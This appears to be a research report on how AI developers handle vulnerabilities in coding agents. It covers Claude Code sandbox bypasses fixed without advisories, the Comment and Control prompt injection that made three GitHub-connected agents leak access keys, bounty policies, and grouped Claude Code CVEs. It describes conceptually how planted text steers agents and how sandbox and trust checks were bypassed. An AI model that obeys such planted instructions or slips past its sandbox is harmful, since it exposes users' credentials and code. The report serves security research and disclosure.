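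Storhaug, Sun and Li (2026), in *Favia*, built such an agent for the related task of finding the commit that fixed a known CVE. It reads the CVE description and explores the code as it stood before each candidate change. It found up to 98% of the fixes, but this must refer to fixes on the shortlist it received, since the ten candidates per flaw included only 48% of all the fixing commits. The method can supply missing commit links for a dataset of published flaws, but it cannot find silent fixes because they have no CVE description for the agent to read.

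Security fixes are harder still to identify in closed programs that developers distribute as machine code. In *Empirical Study of Code Large Language Models for Binary Security Patch Detection*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether 19 models could identify the security fixes among compiled versions of 19,448 changes from five open-source projects, including Linux. The models did poorly without special training. Training them on machine code translated back into something like source code gave an average accuracy 0.173 higher than training them on the low-level instructions. The researchers could check the models' answers because the test programs were open source, but outsiders can't do this for a closed product.

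### Two flaws in Claude Code's network sandbox

The best-documented dispute over silent fixes in an agent tool began with Aonan Guan, who leads cloud and AI security at the home electronics company Wyze Labs. He reported two flaws in Claude Code's sandbox and published an account of what happened.

The sandbox became generally available on 20 October 2025. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, it lets Claude connect only to approved servers, so that an agent misled by prompt injection could not leak sensitive information. The sandbox does this by sending all outgoing traffic through a filter on the user's computer. Much of the code is in a separate open-source library, sandbox-runtime.

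The first flaw affected people who tried to block all network access by approving no servers. The sandbox treated that setting as permission to connect anywhere. According to Guan, the GitHub user bendrucker raised the problem publicly on 18 November, and Guan reported it privately three days later. Anthropic fixed the library on 24 November and released the fixed version of Claude Code on 26 November.

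This flaw does have a public record. *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives a publication date of 4 December and a low severity score of 1.8 out of 10. A study limited to serious vulnerabilities would therefore miss the flaw. The entry lists only sandbox-runtime, in versions before 0.0.16, as affected, so a search for Claude Code's own package would miss it too.

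Guan objects that Claude Code's users never got a warning. Many of them don't know the library exists, and the release note for the repaired version mentioned a correction to how the proxy looked up internet addresses but didn't mention security. He asked for a second CVE for Claude Code itself. *Even Claude agrees* (Lyons, 2026), an article on the technology news site The Register, reports that Anthropic refused because "The root cause is in the library."

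That is a defensible reason not to assign a second CVE number to the same mistake, but it doesn't explain why there was no notice. Anthropic could have published an advisory on Claude Code's page that cited the existing CVE, much as Microsoft lists library flaws that affect its own products.

The second flaw affected users who had approved a group of addresses with a wildcard, such as every address belonging to one company. The filter and the operating system could interpret the same host name differently, so the filter might allow a connection to a forbidden server. An attacker who had already misled the agent through prompt injection could then send out passwords, source code or anything else accessible from the sandbox.

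SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports Anthropic's account that it found the problem itself, fixed it in a public commit to sandbox-runtime on 27 March 2026, and shipped the fix in Claude Code 2.1.88 on 31 March. Guan reported the problem through HackerOne on 3 April. Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate of an internal finding, assigned no CVE and, according to Guan, did not mention the issue in its release notes.

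| | First flaw | Second flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox generally available | 20 October 2025 | 20 October 2025 |
| Report from outside | 18 November (bendrucker), 21 November (Guan) | 3 April 2026 (Guan) |
| Repair in the library | 24 November | 27 March |
| Repair in Claude Code | 26 November | 31 March, according to Anthropic |
| Publication as a vulnerability | 4 December, for the library only | 20 May, by Guan |
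| Exposure time | 37 days | 162 days |
| Response time | 8 days from the first report, 5 from Guan's | −3 days |

The negative response time is calculated correctly, but it does not measure how fast Anthropic responded, because its engineers had found the flaw earlier, on a date the company has not published. Response time should be counted from that date. A study of response times should leave this case out or put it in a separate group of internal findings. The exposure time is still valid, since it does not depend on who found the flaw.

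The fix was visible in the library for four days before Anthropic shipped it in Claude Code, so an attacker reading the commits could have learned of the flaw before users received the fix. Guan gave the first public warning 50 days after that release.

### Where the accounts differ

Guan says the first safe version of Claude Code is 2.1.90, released in April, while Anthropic says it is 2.1.88. *Claude Code Sandbox Bypass, When Agent Egress Becomes the Exfil Path*, a blog post by the security company Penligent, says his analysis covers every version from 2.0.24 to 2.1.89. Guan told Lyons that he doesn't dispute Anthropic's timeline, so it is unclear whether 2.1.88 and 2.1.89 are safe. The difference adds only a few days to the exposure time, but it matters to anyone still running either version. Testing both would settle the question. An official advisory would normally have named the fixed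 version.

Accounts also differ on who found the first flaw. Lyons credits Guan with both, but SecurityWeek attributes the first to a different researcher. The advisory text in GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) thanks bendrucker and does not mention Guan. The dates suggest that both found it, bendrucker three days before Guan.

Some public records of the case exist outside the CVE system. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* (2026) reported the news to Thai users the day after Guan published. The OECD's AI incident monitor also has an entry, *Claude Code AI Sandbox Vulnerability Exposes Sensitive Developer Data* (2026). Its AI-generated summary describes "critical" flaws that Anthropic patched without advisories and credits Guan with finding them. The summary conflates the two cases, since the first flaw had a CVE record with a low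 score. Such entries can help researchers find silent fixes, but their dates and credits need checking against other sources.

### What Anthropic published afterwards

No advisory for the second flaw seems to have appeared in the next few weeks. In mid-July 2026, GitLab's listing for sandbox-runtime still included only the advisory for the first flaw, *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing*. In the statements that SecurityWeek and Lyons quote, Anthropic neither promised an advisory nor announced a change of policy. The company has been able to assign its own CVE identifiers since 28 July, but this does not by itself mean it will announce more of its internal findings.

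Anthropic has published advisories for other flaws in Claude Code's sandbox. GitLab lists one from February 2026, and NIST (2026) dates the record of another to 20 April, between the release of the second fix and Guan's post. GitLab listed a third by July. In all three, Anthropic thanks an outside researcher for reporting the flaw.

The pattern is consistent with Anthropic announcing flaws that outsiders report first but not those its own staff find first. Four sandbox flaws are too few to establish such a rule, and Anthropic may have had another reason for not announcing some of them. OpenAI's CVE policy, which generally excludes internal findings, would produce the same pattern.

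### Whether internal findings need an advisory

The main practical argument for not publishing an advisory is that automatic updates deliver the fix anyway. Most Claude Code users probably had the repair long before Guan published. Anthropic's advisories include a standard notice that users with automatic updates have already received the fix, followed by advice that users who update manually install the latest version, as in the April advisory that GitLab reproduces. Users who update manually got no such advice after the second network flaw.

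Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many people that was. Companies sometimes hold a tool at one version so that an update can't disrupt their work, and other distributors package the library separately. For example, the sandbox-runtime package for Nix, a system for installing software, specifies one exact version. Its users keep the old code until somebody edits the file, as a maintainer did to move it from 0.0.43 to 0.0.44 in a code change hosted by ORNL, a US national laboratory.

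Evidence from Java suggests that these delays can be long. Hasan and colleagues found that projects adopted a fixed release after a median of 10.4 days if they had set up GitHub's Dependabot to propose routine updates, and 110.6 days if they didn't use Dependabot. More careful teams may be more likely to set up Dependabot, so it may not account for the whole difference. The medians also exclude projects that had not updated. Hasan and colleagues could observe an update in only 1,677 of the 44,450 cases in which a project depended on a vulnerable package.

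The same study gives reason not to expect too much from advisories. Hasan and colleagues read a sample of the discussions linked to these updates, and only 7% mentioned the vulnerability. Most projects seem to have installed the fix as part of ordinary maintenance, often months after publication. Automatic updates may well do more than advisories to protect projects in the future.

For 162 days, someone relying on the second setting could have leaked passwords or source code without knowing it, and installing a new version would not undo that. Guan advises affected users who kept credentials within the sandbox's reach to treat the whole period as a possible leak. They could search their network logs and replace their passwords, but only if they knew that the sandbox had failed and when. He also argues that a broken sandbox is worse than none, because users take risks believing that it protects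 them. Anthropic's replies, as quoted in the two news reports, address the timing of the fix but not this point.

The case for secrecy is stronger before users have installed a fix. *Original Sin of npm* (2026), a study of JavaScript packages, notes that maintainers often release security fixes without identifying them as such, and that fixing a flaw before disclosing it gives attackers less time to exploit it. A detailed advisory on release day would help attackers target users who don't yet have the update.

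This is an argument for delay, and it weakens with time. It was already weak for the second sandbox flaw because the fix was in a public commit. Anthropic's spokesperson told Lyons that "Anyone can view" it. Attackers interested in Claude Code have good reason to read the commits to its sandbox, but few ordinary users do. The commit gave attackers most of what an advisory would have, without warning the people at risk.

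Han and colleagues describe a server program whose developers committed a fix on 16 May 2023, but whose vulnerability record, CVE-2024-11680, appeared only on 26 November 2024, 560 days later. By then, most of the affected systems were still vulnerable, and attackers had widely exploited the flaw to take control of servers. Han and colleagues blame the slow updates on the delay in publishing the record. That is plausible, though server software often goes without updates even after a warning. A repeat on that scale is less likely with Claude Code because it updates automatically.

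A developer could also object that announcing every internal fix would overwhelm users with notices. Loose and colleagues provide some support for this objection. Their experts checked a sample of commits without a CVE that earlier datasets had labelled as security fixes. Only 28.8% appeared to fix something an attacker could reasonably exploit, although 66.7% made security-relevant changes to the code. Many unannounced fixes are precautions, and an advisory for each would be of little use.

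The second sandbox flaw let traffic past a limit that the user had deliberately set, so fixing it was more than a precaution. Anthropic considered other sandbox flaws serious enough for advisories when outsiders reported them, and the danger to users does not depend on who finds a flaw first. Closing Guan's report as a duplicate is normal in a bounty programme, where the first finder gets the reward, but it does not affect whether users need a warning.

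Guan told Lyons that companies can reasonably differ over CVE identifiers, but that "the advisory is a must." A delayed advisory would meet most of the objections on both sides, and Anthropic had already used one for Claude Code's list of permitted commands. The same approach in 2026 would have given automatic updates time to spread and then let the remaining users know which versions and dates to check.

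## Reports that developers decline to treat as vulnerabilities

An advisory normally appears only if the developer agrees there was something to announce. If not, the developer's reasons usually stay in a bug bounty ticket, the private record of a report and the messages about it. Outsiders tend to learn of a refusal only when the finder publishes it, as Guan did after Anthropic closed his second sandbox report as a duplicate.

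### What a bounty ticket records

A ticket contains facts that advisories usually omit: the date of the report, whether the finder and the developer disagreed about severity, how much the developer paid, and why the developer closed the report.

Tickets often describe a working attack on software that users have not yet updated, so finders and developers both have reason to keep them private at first. The developer still has a lot of control over publication afterwards. In the 7 May 2026 version of its bounty rules, Anthropic supports a finder's right to publish but asks finders not to reveal even that a flaw exists until the company has given written permission. Finders also have much more reason to publish a ticket when they think the developer was wrong than when their report led to a fix and an advisory. Disputes are therefore probably far more common among published tickets than among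 tickets in general.

Developers close reports without a fix for four common reasons, which a study should not treat alike.

| Reason for closure | What the developer means | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | Somebody reported the flaw earlier, or the developer already knew of it | A real flaw, dated from the earlier report or discovery |
| Informative | The report is useful but does not call for a security fix | A refusal that needs an independent check |
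| Out of scope | The scope rule excludes this product or kind of flaw | A refusal that leaves open whether an attacker could exploit the flaw |
| Intended behaviour | The product is supposed to work this way | A disagreement about what the product should allow |

A report closed as a "duplicate" may describe a flaw that nobody had reported before. In May 2026 Anthropic was working on a general fix for flaws that let commands bypass Claude Code's permission prompt. It still welcomed reports of such flaws, but warned that it would probably close them as duplicates if the general fix was going to cover them.

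The share of reports that a developer refuses is weak evidence by itself, because many reports are wrong. Anthropic's rules allow it to close false or purely theoretical reports from scanners and AI systems as "Not Applicable". The Next Web's *AI is flooding bug bounties* describes programmes strained by flaws found with AI. Microsoft paid more than $20 million to 562 researchers in its latest bounty year, up from about $17 million to 344 the year before, and Apple limited how many reports one researcher can file. A developer that receives more bad reports will refuse a larger share of all its reports, even if its standards haven't changed.

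### The policies of 264 AI companies

Researchers can study the rules that developers apply to tickets, even though they can't read most of the tickets themselves. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) examines the disclosure policies of 264 companies from the AI product lists of Gartner, a market research firm. About 40% paid bounties and 16% accepted reports without paying. 21 companies gave only a contact address or similar channel, and 96 had no reporting channel that the team could find.

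The team sorted the companies into three groups. The 46 "proactive" companies mentioned AI flaws and offered some way to report them. The 115 "silent" companies accepted security reports but did not mention AI. The remaining 103 were "restrictive", a label that is easy to misread. Of these, 96 were the companies with no channel for reports of any kind, so they had taken no public position on AI flaws. Only 7 companies, less than 3% of the sample, explicitly refused reports about AI, and one of them, the bank Nubank, described its exclusion as temporary. (The paper also gives 48 as the number of companies that mentioned AI flaws, but the 46 proactive companies and the 7 refusals make 53, so it may have classified a few companies inconsistently.)

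A developer whose policy does not mention AI may still treat flaws in its agent as vulnerabilities. Cursor's policy did not mention AI, but Cursor had patched a flaw that let prompt injection make its coding agent run an attacker's code, and had published an advisory.

Among the policies that named specific problems, ten accepted prompt injection and four excluded it, while three accepted jailbreaks and eight excluded them. All nine policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data through an AI system accepted it. The numbers are small, but the pattern makes sense, because a company that has promised to protect its customers' data has to care about a leak whatever technique caused it. The most common reasons for excluding a problem were that it had no demonstrable effect on security (eight companies) or that the model was behaving as expected (seven). Five mentioned results that could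 not be reproduced consistently.

The study describes policies as they stood in August 2025, and some have changed a lot since. OpenAI was then one of eight companies that sent AI problems to a separate channel without rewards, but seven months later it began paying for some of them. Judging a refusal therefore requires the policy that applied on the day of the report. Anthropic's rules explicitly keep earlier reports under the policy in force when they were made. Old policies are often available, and Piao and colleagues recovered many from the Internet Archive and the change logs of bounty platforms.

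### Where the large developers set the limit

OpenAI (2026) announced its Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March. It covers prompt injection by a third party that takes over a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak the user's sensitive information. Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* lists the Atlas browser and the coding agent Codex among the products covered, and gives the top reward as $7,500. Jailbreaks remain out of scope.

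OpenAI's bounty programme requires an attack to work at least half the time. This spares staff from investigating one-off results, but it also excludes attacks that could do real harm. If a planted text succeeds one time in ten and 20 agents read it independently, the chance that at least one follows it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The programme also accepts problems that do not meet OpenAI's criteria for a security vulnerability, so OpenAI may pay for and fix an agent flaw that never gets a CVE identifier.

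Anthropic's bounty rules of May 2026 do not mention prompt injection. They exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, which finders can report to a separate e-mail address. They do cover flaws in Anthropic's code, so a finder who used prompt injection would have to show that it got past one of the product's barriers. The rules also exclude some actions that users have chosen to permit. For example, in a mode that accepts edits automatically, Claude Code can change any file in its working folder, and other software may then run those files. Anthropic considers this the responsibility of the user who switched the mode on. Its product documentation also makes users responsible for checking the commands they approve.

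The most detailed rules come from GitHub, which Microsoft owns. In November 2026 they covered several versions of its Copilot assistant, including a coding agent that people can assign to an issue. To earn a reward, a finder must show that planted text influenced Copilot's output and that this had a concrete result, such as access to another customer's data or an action that skipped a required confirmation. If the text of an issue steers the coding agent within the repository it was assigned to, GitHub considers this intended behavior. A report becomes eligible if the agent reaches a repository, secret or network address outside that assignment, or if the agent's changes enter a protected part of the project without the required review.

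GitHub sends reports about Copilot Chat in the Visual Studio Code editor to Microsoft's bounty programme. According to Piao and colleagues, in August 2025 Microsoft had a separate table for rating the severity of AI flaws and had revised its AI rules more often than any other company in the study. Google did not accept jailbreak reports at that time, partly because jailbreaks affect only the user's own session. It had a dedicated channel for reporting abuse risks.

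Rules like GitHub's are fairly easy to apply, because the person reporting a problem can show that an agent crossed a defined limit. But an agent can also do damage within its limits. If planted text leads Copilot to propose insecure code and a reviewer approves it, GitHub treats the result as the reviewer's decision. The project may then contain a serious flaw that no bounty payment or advisory links to the agent.

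### Three responses to Comment and Control

Developers' responses to reports are usually hard to compare because the reports concern different flaws. *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft Claude Code Gemini Cli*, a post Guan published in April 2026, allows a fairer comparison because it describes one class of flaw in three developers' products. Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review checks proposed code changes for security problems, Google's Gemini CLI Action handles routine project work, and GitHub Copilot Agent writes code for issues that people assign to it. All three read text on GitHub that outsiders can write, and prompt injection through that text made them reveal secret access keys. Guan found the first case himself and worked on the others with researchers from Johns Hopkins University.

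The report dates below come from Black & White Path's *Prompt Injection Threat*. The other details come from Guan's post and two news reports, SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* and Lyons's *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (2026).

| | Anthropic | Google | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 17 October 2025 | 29 October 2025 | 8 February 2026 |
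| Response | Accepted it and rated it critical (9.4 out of 10) | Accepted it | Closed it as informative, then reopened it |
| Payment | $100, in November | $1,337 | $500, in March |
| Change | Blocked one command and added a warning to the documentation | Added protective instructions to the model's prompt | Announced no fix, but was exploring further restrictions |
| CVE or advisory by 15 April 2026 | None | None | None |

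The payments do not indicate severity, since Anthropic rated the flaw critical but paid the least. Its May 2026 rules offer $100 for reports that lead it to document a security risk. If the same rule applied in November, Anthropic may have classed the report mainly as a documentation matter, although it also changed the code. It told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". The documentation now advises people to use the tool only on code changes from trusted sources.

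GitHub at first called the problem a known issue and told Guan it could not reproduce his result. Guan replied with evidence from Copilot's code that GitHub had built a filter to prevent this kind of exposure. GitHub then reopened the report, paid him and marked it resolved. In its final message, however, GitHub called the exposure an "architectural limitation" that it was still looking for ways to restrict. Black & White Path lists a fix as deployed, which is hard to reconcile with that message. A study that used the date the ticket was resolved as the fix date would record a response time of 21 to 51 days for a flaw that GitHub had not said it had fixed.

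The other two repairs were probably incomplete. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google's agent kept the same tools, so it could still do the same damage if the new instructions failed. He thought his method would still work in principle against Anthropic's tool with a different command, though he had not attempted a full bypass after the fix. VibecodedThis' *Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments* places Google's change in October or November 2025, but this date has little support elsewhere.

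Guan told Lyons that some users were pinned to a vulnerable version. None of the three companies answered Lyons's questions. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* adds that vulnerability scanners cannot flag a flaw that has no CVE. The missing advisories matter most to users of the Anthropic and Google tools, who choose which version to run. Copilot Agent runs on GitHub's infrastructure, so its users have nothing to update, but they might still have wanted to replace leaked keys.

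A dataset of CVE records would include none of these three flaws. In Shen and colleagues' categories, Anthropic and probably Google would count as having acted within 60 days with a mitigation that left the flaw exploitable. GitHub would count as having replied without acting.

### Whether the danger belongs to the feature

Some developers reject a report because they believe the danger comes with the feature and that whoever installs the product must manage it. Shen and colleagues collected such comments from public GitHub threads. One was about users being able to run Python code in Langflow, a program for building agents. A Langflow developer doubted that even a sandbox would keep out malicious users, because "there are too many ways to escape it", and thought administrators should not let clients run code.

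LlamaIndex, a framework that connects language models to data, has a function that turns ordinary questions into database commands. An attacker could phrase a question so that the command deleted a table. A developer replied that such features will always have exploits, and that people who build on LlamaIndex have to understand the risk. The project's security policy generally excluded flaws of this kind from bounties and CVE identifiers. This flaw and the one in Langflow have CVE records anyway, so a developer's refusal does not always keep a flaw out of vulnerability databases.

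MetaGPT's developers gave a more practical reason for hesitating. Their agent has to run the software it writes in order to test it, and some legitimate programs delete files. A restriction that blocked every harmful deletion could also stop the agent from testing a clean-up program.

The developers have a reasonable argument, since LlamaIndex's maintainers cannot know which database a user will connect, but the user can give the agent a read-only account. Guan agrees that an agent has to read text from outsiders to do its work, but he blames the developers for giving it powerful commands and secret keys in the same place. An agent that reviews code may not need to run commands, so Anthropic could have removed that ability without defeating the tool's purpose. This would be harder for Langflow, because people install it partly to run code.

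Users may not take the necessary precautions. Shen and colleagues doubt users' expertise and point out that many may put convenience first. They did not measure how people configure these tools, but the thousands of Flowise servers reachable over the internet suggest that many administrators do not keep agent builders on private networks. Shen and colleagues would like tools that recommend a safe configuration for each use and warn about dangerous ones.

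Comment and Control shows how a developer and its users can share responsibility. By default, GitHub does not give a project's secrets to automated jobs triggered by pull requests from forks, so some attacks on Anthropic's tool would have worked only if the project's owner had loosened that setting. But Anthropic published its warning only after Guan's report, and people who had already installed the tool had little reason to reread the documentation. A developer who relies on users to configure a product safely has to make sure they hear about newly discovered dangers.

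GitHub's argument that users are responsible for what they approve has a similar weakness, because it depends on users being able to see what they are approving. In the Copilot case, the person who assigned the issue to the agent could not see the attacker's instructions on the page.

### An audit of nine frameworks

Most evidence about refusals comes from individual disputes. *What I Learned Auditing 9 AI Agent Frameworks* (Lusk, 2025) is closer to a sample, because Lusk counted what happened to all his reports. The post is dated April 2025 but was probably written in 2026, since one of his targets, OpenClaw, did not exist then. He spent about a month reading the frameworks' code. Wherever he found a security check, he looked for other routes to the same data that lacked it.

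Lusk filed 18 advisories. Developers accepted and patched 6, closed 2 as disputed or by design, and were still handling 7 when he wrote. His table does not account for the other 3. Developers had accepted 6 of the 8 reports with a known decision (75%), or a third of all 18 reports. If they later accepted the other 10, the rate would be 16 of 18 (89%). With so few cases and so many still open, the audit is weak evidence of how often developers refuse valid reports.

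Lusk's count is more informative about timing. OpenClaw's team accepted and patched three of the findings within hours, so half of the completed fixes came from one very fast project. Slower developers' fixes would appear only if Lusk updated his count. The average response time for the six patched reports would be far too optimistic as an estimate for all nine frameworks.

The developers of LangGraph, a framework for building agents, closed one of the two reports because they considered the behaviour to be by design. Lusk disagreed at first but came to understand their reasoning, and he regards such a refusal as legitimate if the documentation describes the behaviour. Someone who read only the ticket would not know that Lusk had changed his mind.

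Lusk also found a problem that he published without reporting it to LlamaIndex, because the framework's security policy excluded prompt injection. He put a document with planted instructions into a collection that a LlamaIndex agent could search. With one of the framework's search tools, the agent chose the wrong tool in 50% to 83% of tests that used explicit instructions. With another, which summarised documents before the agent saw them, the planted text had no measurable effect. Lusk thought the exclusion reasonable, but it left no ticket for a researcher to count, so a strict scope rule can lower the number of refusals as well as the number of advisories.

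### How refusals distort speed and completeness

Suppose two developers each receive reports of the same 100 real flaws, 60 easy to fix and 40 hard. Developer A fixes the easy ones within 60 days and rejects the hard ones as intended behaviour. Developer B accepts all 100, fixes the easy ones just as quickly, and later fixes 20 of the hard ones. Both publish a record of every flaw they accept.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
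|---|---|---|
| Flaws with a public record | 60 | 100 |
| Recorded flaws fixed within 60 days | 60 (100%) | 60 (60%) |
| Recorded flaws fixed by the end of the study | 60 (100%) | 80 (80%) |
| All reported flaws fixed by the end of the study | 60% | 80% |

Developer A looks faster and more thorough, although Developer B's users are better protected. The Kaplan–Meier method cannot correct this, because it can account only for unfixed flaws that are recorded in the data, and the flaws that A declined to treat as vulnerabilities are missing.

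The effect is likely to be strong for agent tools because the flaws that developers refuse to treat as vulnerabilities are often hard to fix. When developers in Shen and colleagues' study admitted a risk but took no action, the tool usually acted on unchecked model output, the kind of flaw whose mitigations failed most often. A dataset without the refused reports therefore omits many of the flaws whose fixes would have been most likely to fail.

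Refusals can also make a developer's record look worse than it is. A study would count the Langflow flaw as open throughout, even though the developer had answered the report and explained its decision. If the developer was right that the report described no vulnerability, there was nothing to fix. Shen and colleagues' "no response" group of 52 flaws includes disputed reports. Developers dealt effectively with 116 of 221 flaws (52%) if all 52 were real vulnerabilities, or 116 of 169 (69%) if none were.

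A study that counts refusals separately should also record the developer's stated reason for each one and the scope rule in force at the time. It can then give its results twice, once counting the refused reports as unfixed flaws and once excluding them. The case for counting a refused report as a flaw is much stronger if someone has independently reproduced the attack. Reports that a developer reopens, as GitHub did with Guan's, should keep their original date, because users were at risk while the report was disputed.

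## What the records of the large AI developers show

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and GitHub all make coding agents that do similar work, but the public records of these products differ greatly. Anthropic has announced most of Claude Code's known flaws in its own advisories. The most detailed accounts of flaws in OpenAI's Codex CLI, which also runs in the programmer's terminal, come from outside researchers. Readers can use these records to compare the companies to some extent, but much less than they might expect from the number of entries.

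### Counting and grouping Claude Code's flaws

Radical Notion's page *Anthropics claude-code Vulnerabilities* lists 34 CVE records for Claude Code since 2025, and its page *Anthropic claude code Vulnerabilities* lists 26. The site treats the two spellings as separate products, so a researcher who opened only the shorter list would miss at least eight records. None of the 34 flaws was on CISA's list of vulnerabilities exploited in real attacks, though three had a public exploit.

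By early February 2026, stack.watch's *Anthropic Claude Code* had 20 records. Around the same time, ecosyste.ms' *Security Advisories for @anthropic-ai/claude-code in npm* also listed 20 advisories, all but one of them also in stack.watch's list. The exception was an advisory about an unclear warning, which has no CVE identifier. The ecosyste.ms list left out a flaw from October 2025 involving symbolic links. By 13 May, stack.watch's list had grown to 29 records, two of them for the separate Claude Desktop app.

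Duplicates can also inflate a count. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Anthropic-Ai/Claude-Code package* listed CVE-2025-52882, the missing identity check in the editor extensions, twice. One of the two entries now contains only a note that it duplicates another, and GitLab dates that entry's last update to January 2026. A researcher who saved the list in 2025 could have counted the flaw twice.

The 29 records in stack.watch's list fall into these groups:

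| Group | What went wrong | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Command checks | Claude Code misjudged a command and let it run or write files without asking | 9 |
| Actions before trust | Claude Code ran code, sent data or skipped its question before the user had agreed to trust a folder | 7 |
| Path and address checks | Claude Code accepted a file or web address that it should have refused | 4 |
| Sandbox limits | A program inside the sandbox could affect files outside it or change Claude Code's settings | 2 |
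| Other flaws in Claude Code | Mostly command injection, plus the editor extensions and a Windows settings folder | 5 |
| Claude Desktop | Unsafe file creation and a missing check on remote servers | 2 |

Some records could go in more than one group. For example, Claude Code misread some Zsh shell syntax, which let a command write outside the project folder. This could be grouped by its cause, as a parsing error, or by its result, as a path violation.

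### Repeated weaknesses in Claude Code

Anthropic fixed the nine flaws in command checks in nine different versions, from 1.0.4 to 2.0.74. Most concern a different command or piece of shell syntax, but two concern the same text-editing command, sed. A command shell allows so many ways to write the same instruction that a program checking commands can easily miss one. Anthropic seems to have repaired the check case by case, much as LangChain extended PALChain's filter.

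A researcher who searched for repeated weaknesses by category could miss this pattern, because the nine flaws have five different labels in stack.watch's list, including shell injection, directory traversal and improper input validation. The benchmark from Afonso and colleagues defines a recurrence as a later advisory in the same weakness class, so it would probably count only some of the nine.

No new flaw of this kind appears on the list between 6 February and 13 May 2026. Anthropic may have improved the check, but its plan to close many such reports as duplicates would also reduce the number of records without making the product safer.

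The clearest example of a repeated flaw involves rules that forbid Claude Code to read certain files. In October 2025, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Code could bypass such a rule through a symbolic link, and said version 1.0.120 fixed the problem (CVE-2025-59829). In February 2026, it disclosed almost exactly the same problem, fixed in version 2.1.7 (CVE-2026-25724). Both flaws affected the check that enforces these rules, so the first fix was probably incomplete, or a later change undid it. Outsiders can't tell which without the code. The October record is the one missing from ecosyste.ms' list, so anyone relying on that list would miss the repetition.

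Three later flaws also involved symbolic links. One let a sandboxed program redirect a file that Claude Code then wrote outside the sandbox. Another, according to GitLab's *@anthropic-ai/claude-code has an Insecure Temporary File in /copy Command* (2026), let one user of a shared computer overwrite another's files. GitLab's *Sandbox Escape via Git Worktree Path Confusion Allows Unsandboxed Code Execution* (2026) describes the third. Finding all such flaws at once would probably require reviewing every place where Claude Code follows a file path.

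Two other vulnerabilities, both in Claude Code, came from the same programming error. Claude Code compared only the beginning of a folder's path with the permitted one, so a folder with a similar name could pass (CVE-2025-54794). It also compared only the beginning of a web address with its list of trusted sites (CVE-2026-24052). Anthropic fixed the path check in version 0.2.111 and the address check several months later, in version 1.0.111. If the faulty address check already existed when Anthropic fixed the path check, a search for similar comparisons could have found it.

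Some later flaws came from new code. CVE-2026-40068 let a project skip the prompt that asks whether the user trusts a folder. It affected only versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83, so Anthropic must have introduced it after fixing another way to skip the prompt in 2.1.53.

### Check Point's three reports

Claude Code asks users whether they trust a folder because a project's settings can make the agent run commands. Most advisories don't say when the flaw was reported, but *Caught in the Hook* (2026), by Donenfeld and Vanunu of the security company Check Point, gives full dates for three flaws related to this question.

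They reported the first on 21 July 2025. It concerned hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set moments, such as the start of a session. A project could define its own hooks, and they ran as soon as the user agreed to trust the folder. Donenfeld and Vanunu expected Claude Code to ask again before running the hooks, because the wording of the trust question referred to running files "with your permission".

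Anthropic fixed a vulnerability in Claude Code by making its startup warning clearer. According to the advisory, GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6, the old warning did not make clear that accepting would let Claude Code run files without further confirmation. GitLab's *Claude Code Vulnerable to Arbitrary Code Execution Due to Insufficient Startup Warning* (2025) reproduces the advisory, which lists 1.0.87 as the fixed version and rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10.

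Whether this is a complete fix depends on what the product had promised. If users should be able to trust a folder and still approve each command in it, the flaw remained, because a hostile project's hooks would still run after the user accepted. Shen and colleagues would probably have classed the change as a security notice, which normally leaves a flaw exploitable. Anthropic could reply that trusting a folder is meant to include trusting its hooks, and that the new text corrected the only mistake, which was failing to tell users so.

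Donenfeld and Vanunu thought the new warning would make it much harder to persuade users to accept a malicious project, but they did not test this on users. *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026), the security company Trend Micro's account of a hacking contest, gives a reason for doubt, since it found that coding agents ask people to accept risks they may be unable to judge. A dataset should therefore record this case as a changed warning, separately from fixes that stop the commands.

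The two later fixes did change what Claude Code does. Donenfeld and Vanunu reported on 3 September that a project could approve its own MCP servers and run their commands before the user had answered the question (CVE-2025-59536). Anthropic made the servers wait for approval whatever the project's settings. On 28 October the researchers reported that a project could redirect Claude Code's traffic, including the user's access key, to an attacker before the user had answered (CVE-2026-21852). Anthropic then delayed all network requests until the user had agreed.

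Anthropic took 36, 19 and 61 days to fix the three flaws. Donenfeld and Vanunu say the first fix came from a joint process of refinement, so the 36 days include discussion of the wording. All three reports came from the same people within 99 days and concerned the same part of the product, which looks like a concentrated audit. The short gaps between the reports are not evidence that each fix had failed.

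### Publication delays and the sentence about updates

Anthropic published its advisories on these three flaws 3, 11 and 24 days after the fixes. It took much longer to publish some others. Exact release dates are often missing, but the order of the version numbers can show the minimum delay between a fix and its advisory. For example, version 1.0.20 must have come out before 1.0.24, which Anthropic released on 13 June 2025.

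| Flaw | Fixed version | The version existed by | Record published | Minimum publication lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-54794 | 0.2.111 | 28 May 2025, when 1.0.4 came out | 5 August 2025 | 69 days |
| CVE-2025-54795 | 1.0.20 | 13 June 2025, when 1.0.24 came out | 5 August 2025 | 53 days |
| CVE-2025-66032 | 1.0.93 | 10 September 2025, when records named 1.0.105 as a fix | 3 December 2025 | 84 days |
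| CVE-2026-24052 | 1.0.111 | 3 October 2025, when a record named 1.0.111 as a fix | 3 February 2026 | 123 days |

Version 1.0.111 fixed both CVE-2026-24052 and CVE-2025-59536, the flaw involving MCP servers. The two records appeared four months apart, and Anthropic has given no public reason for the gap. The time users needed to install the update can't explain it, because both fixes arrived in the same release.

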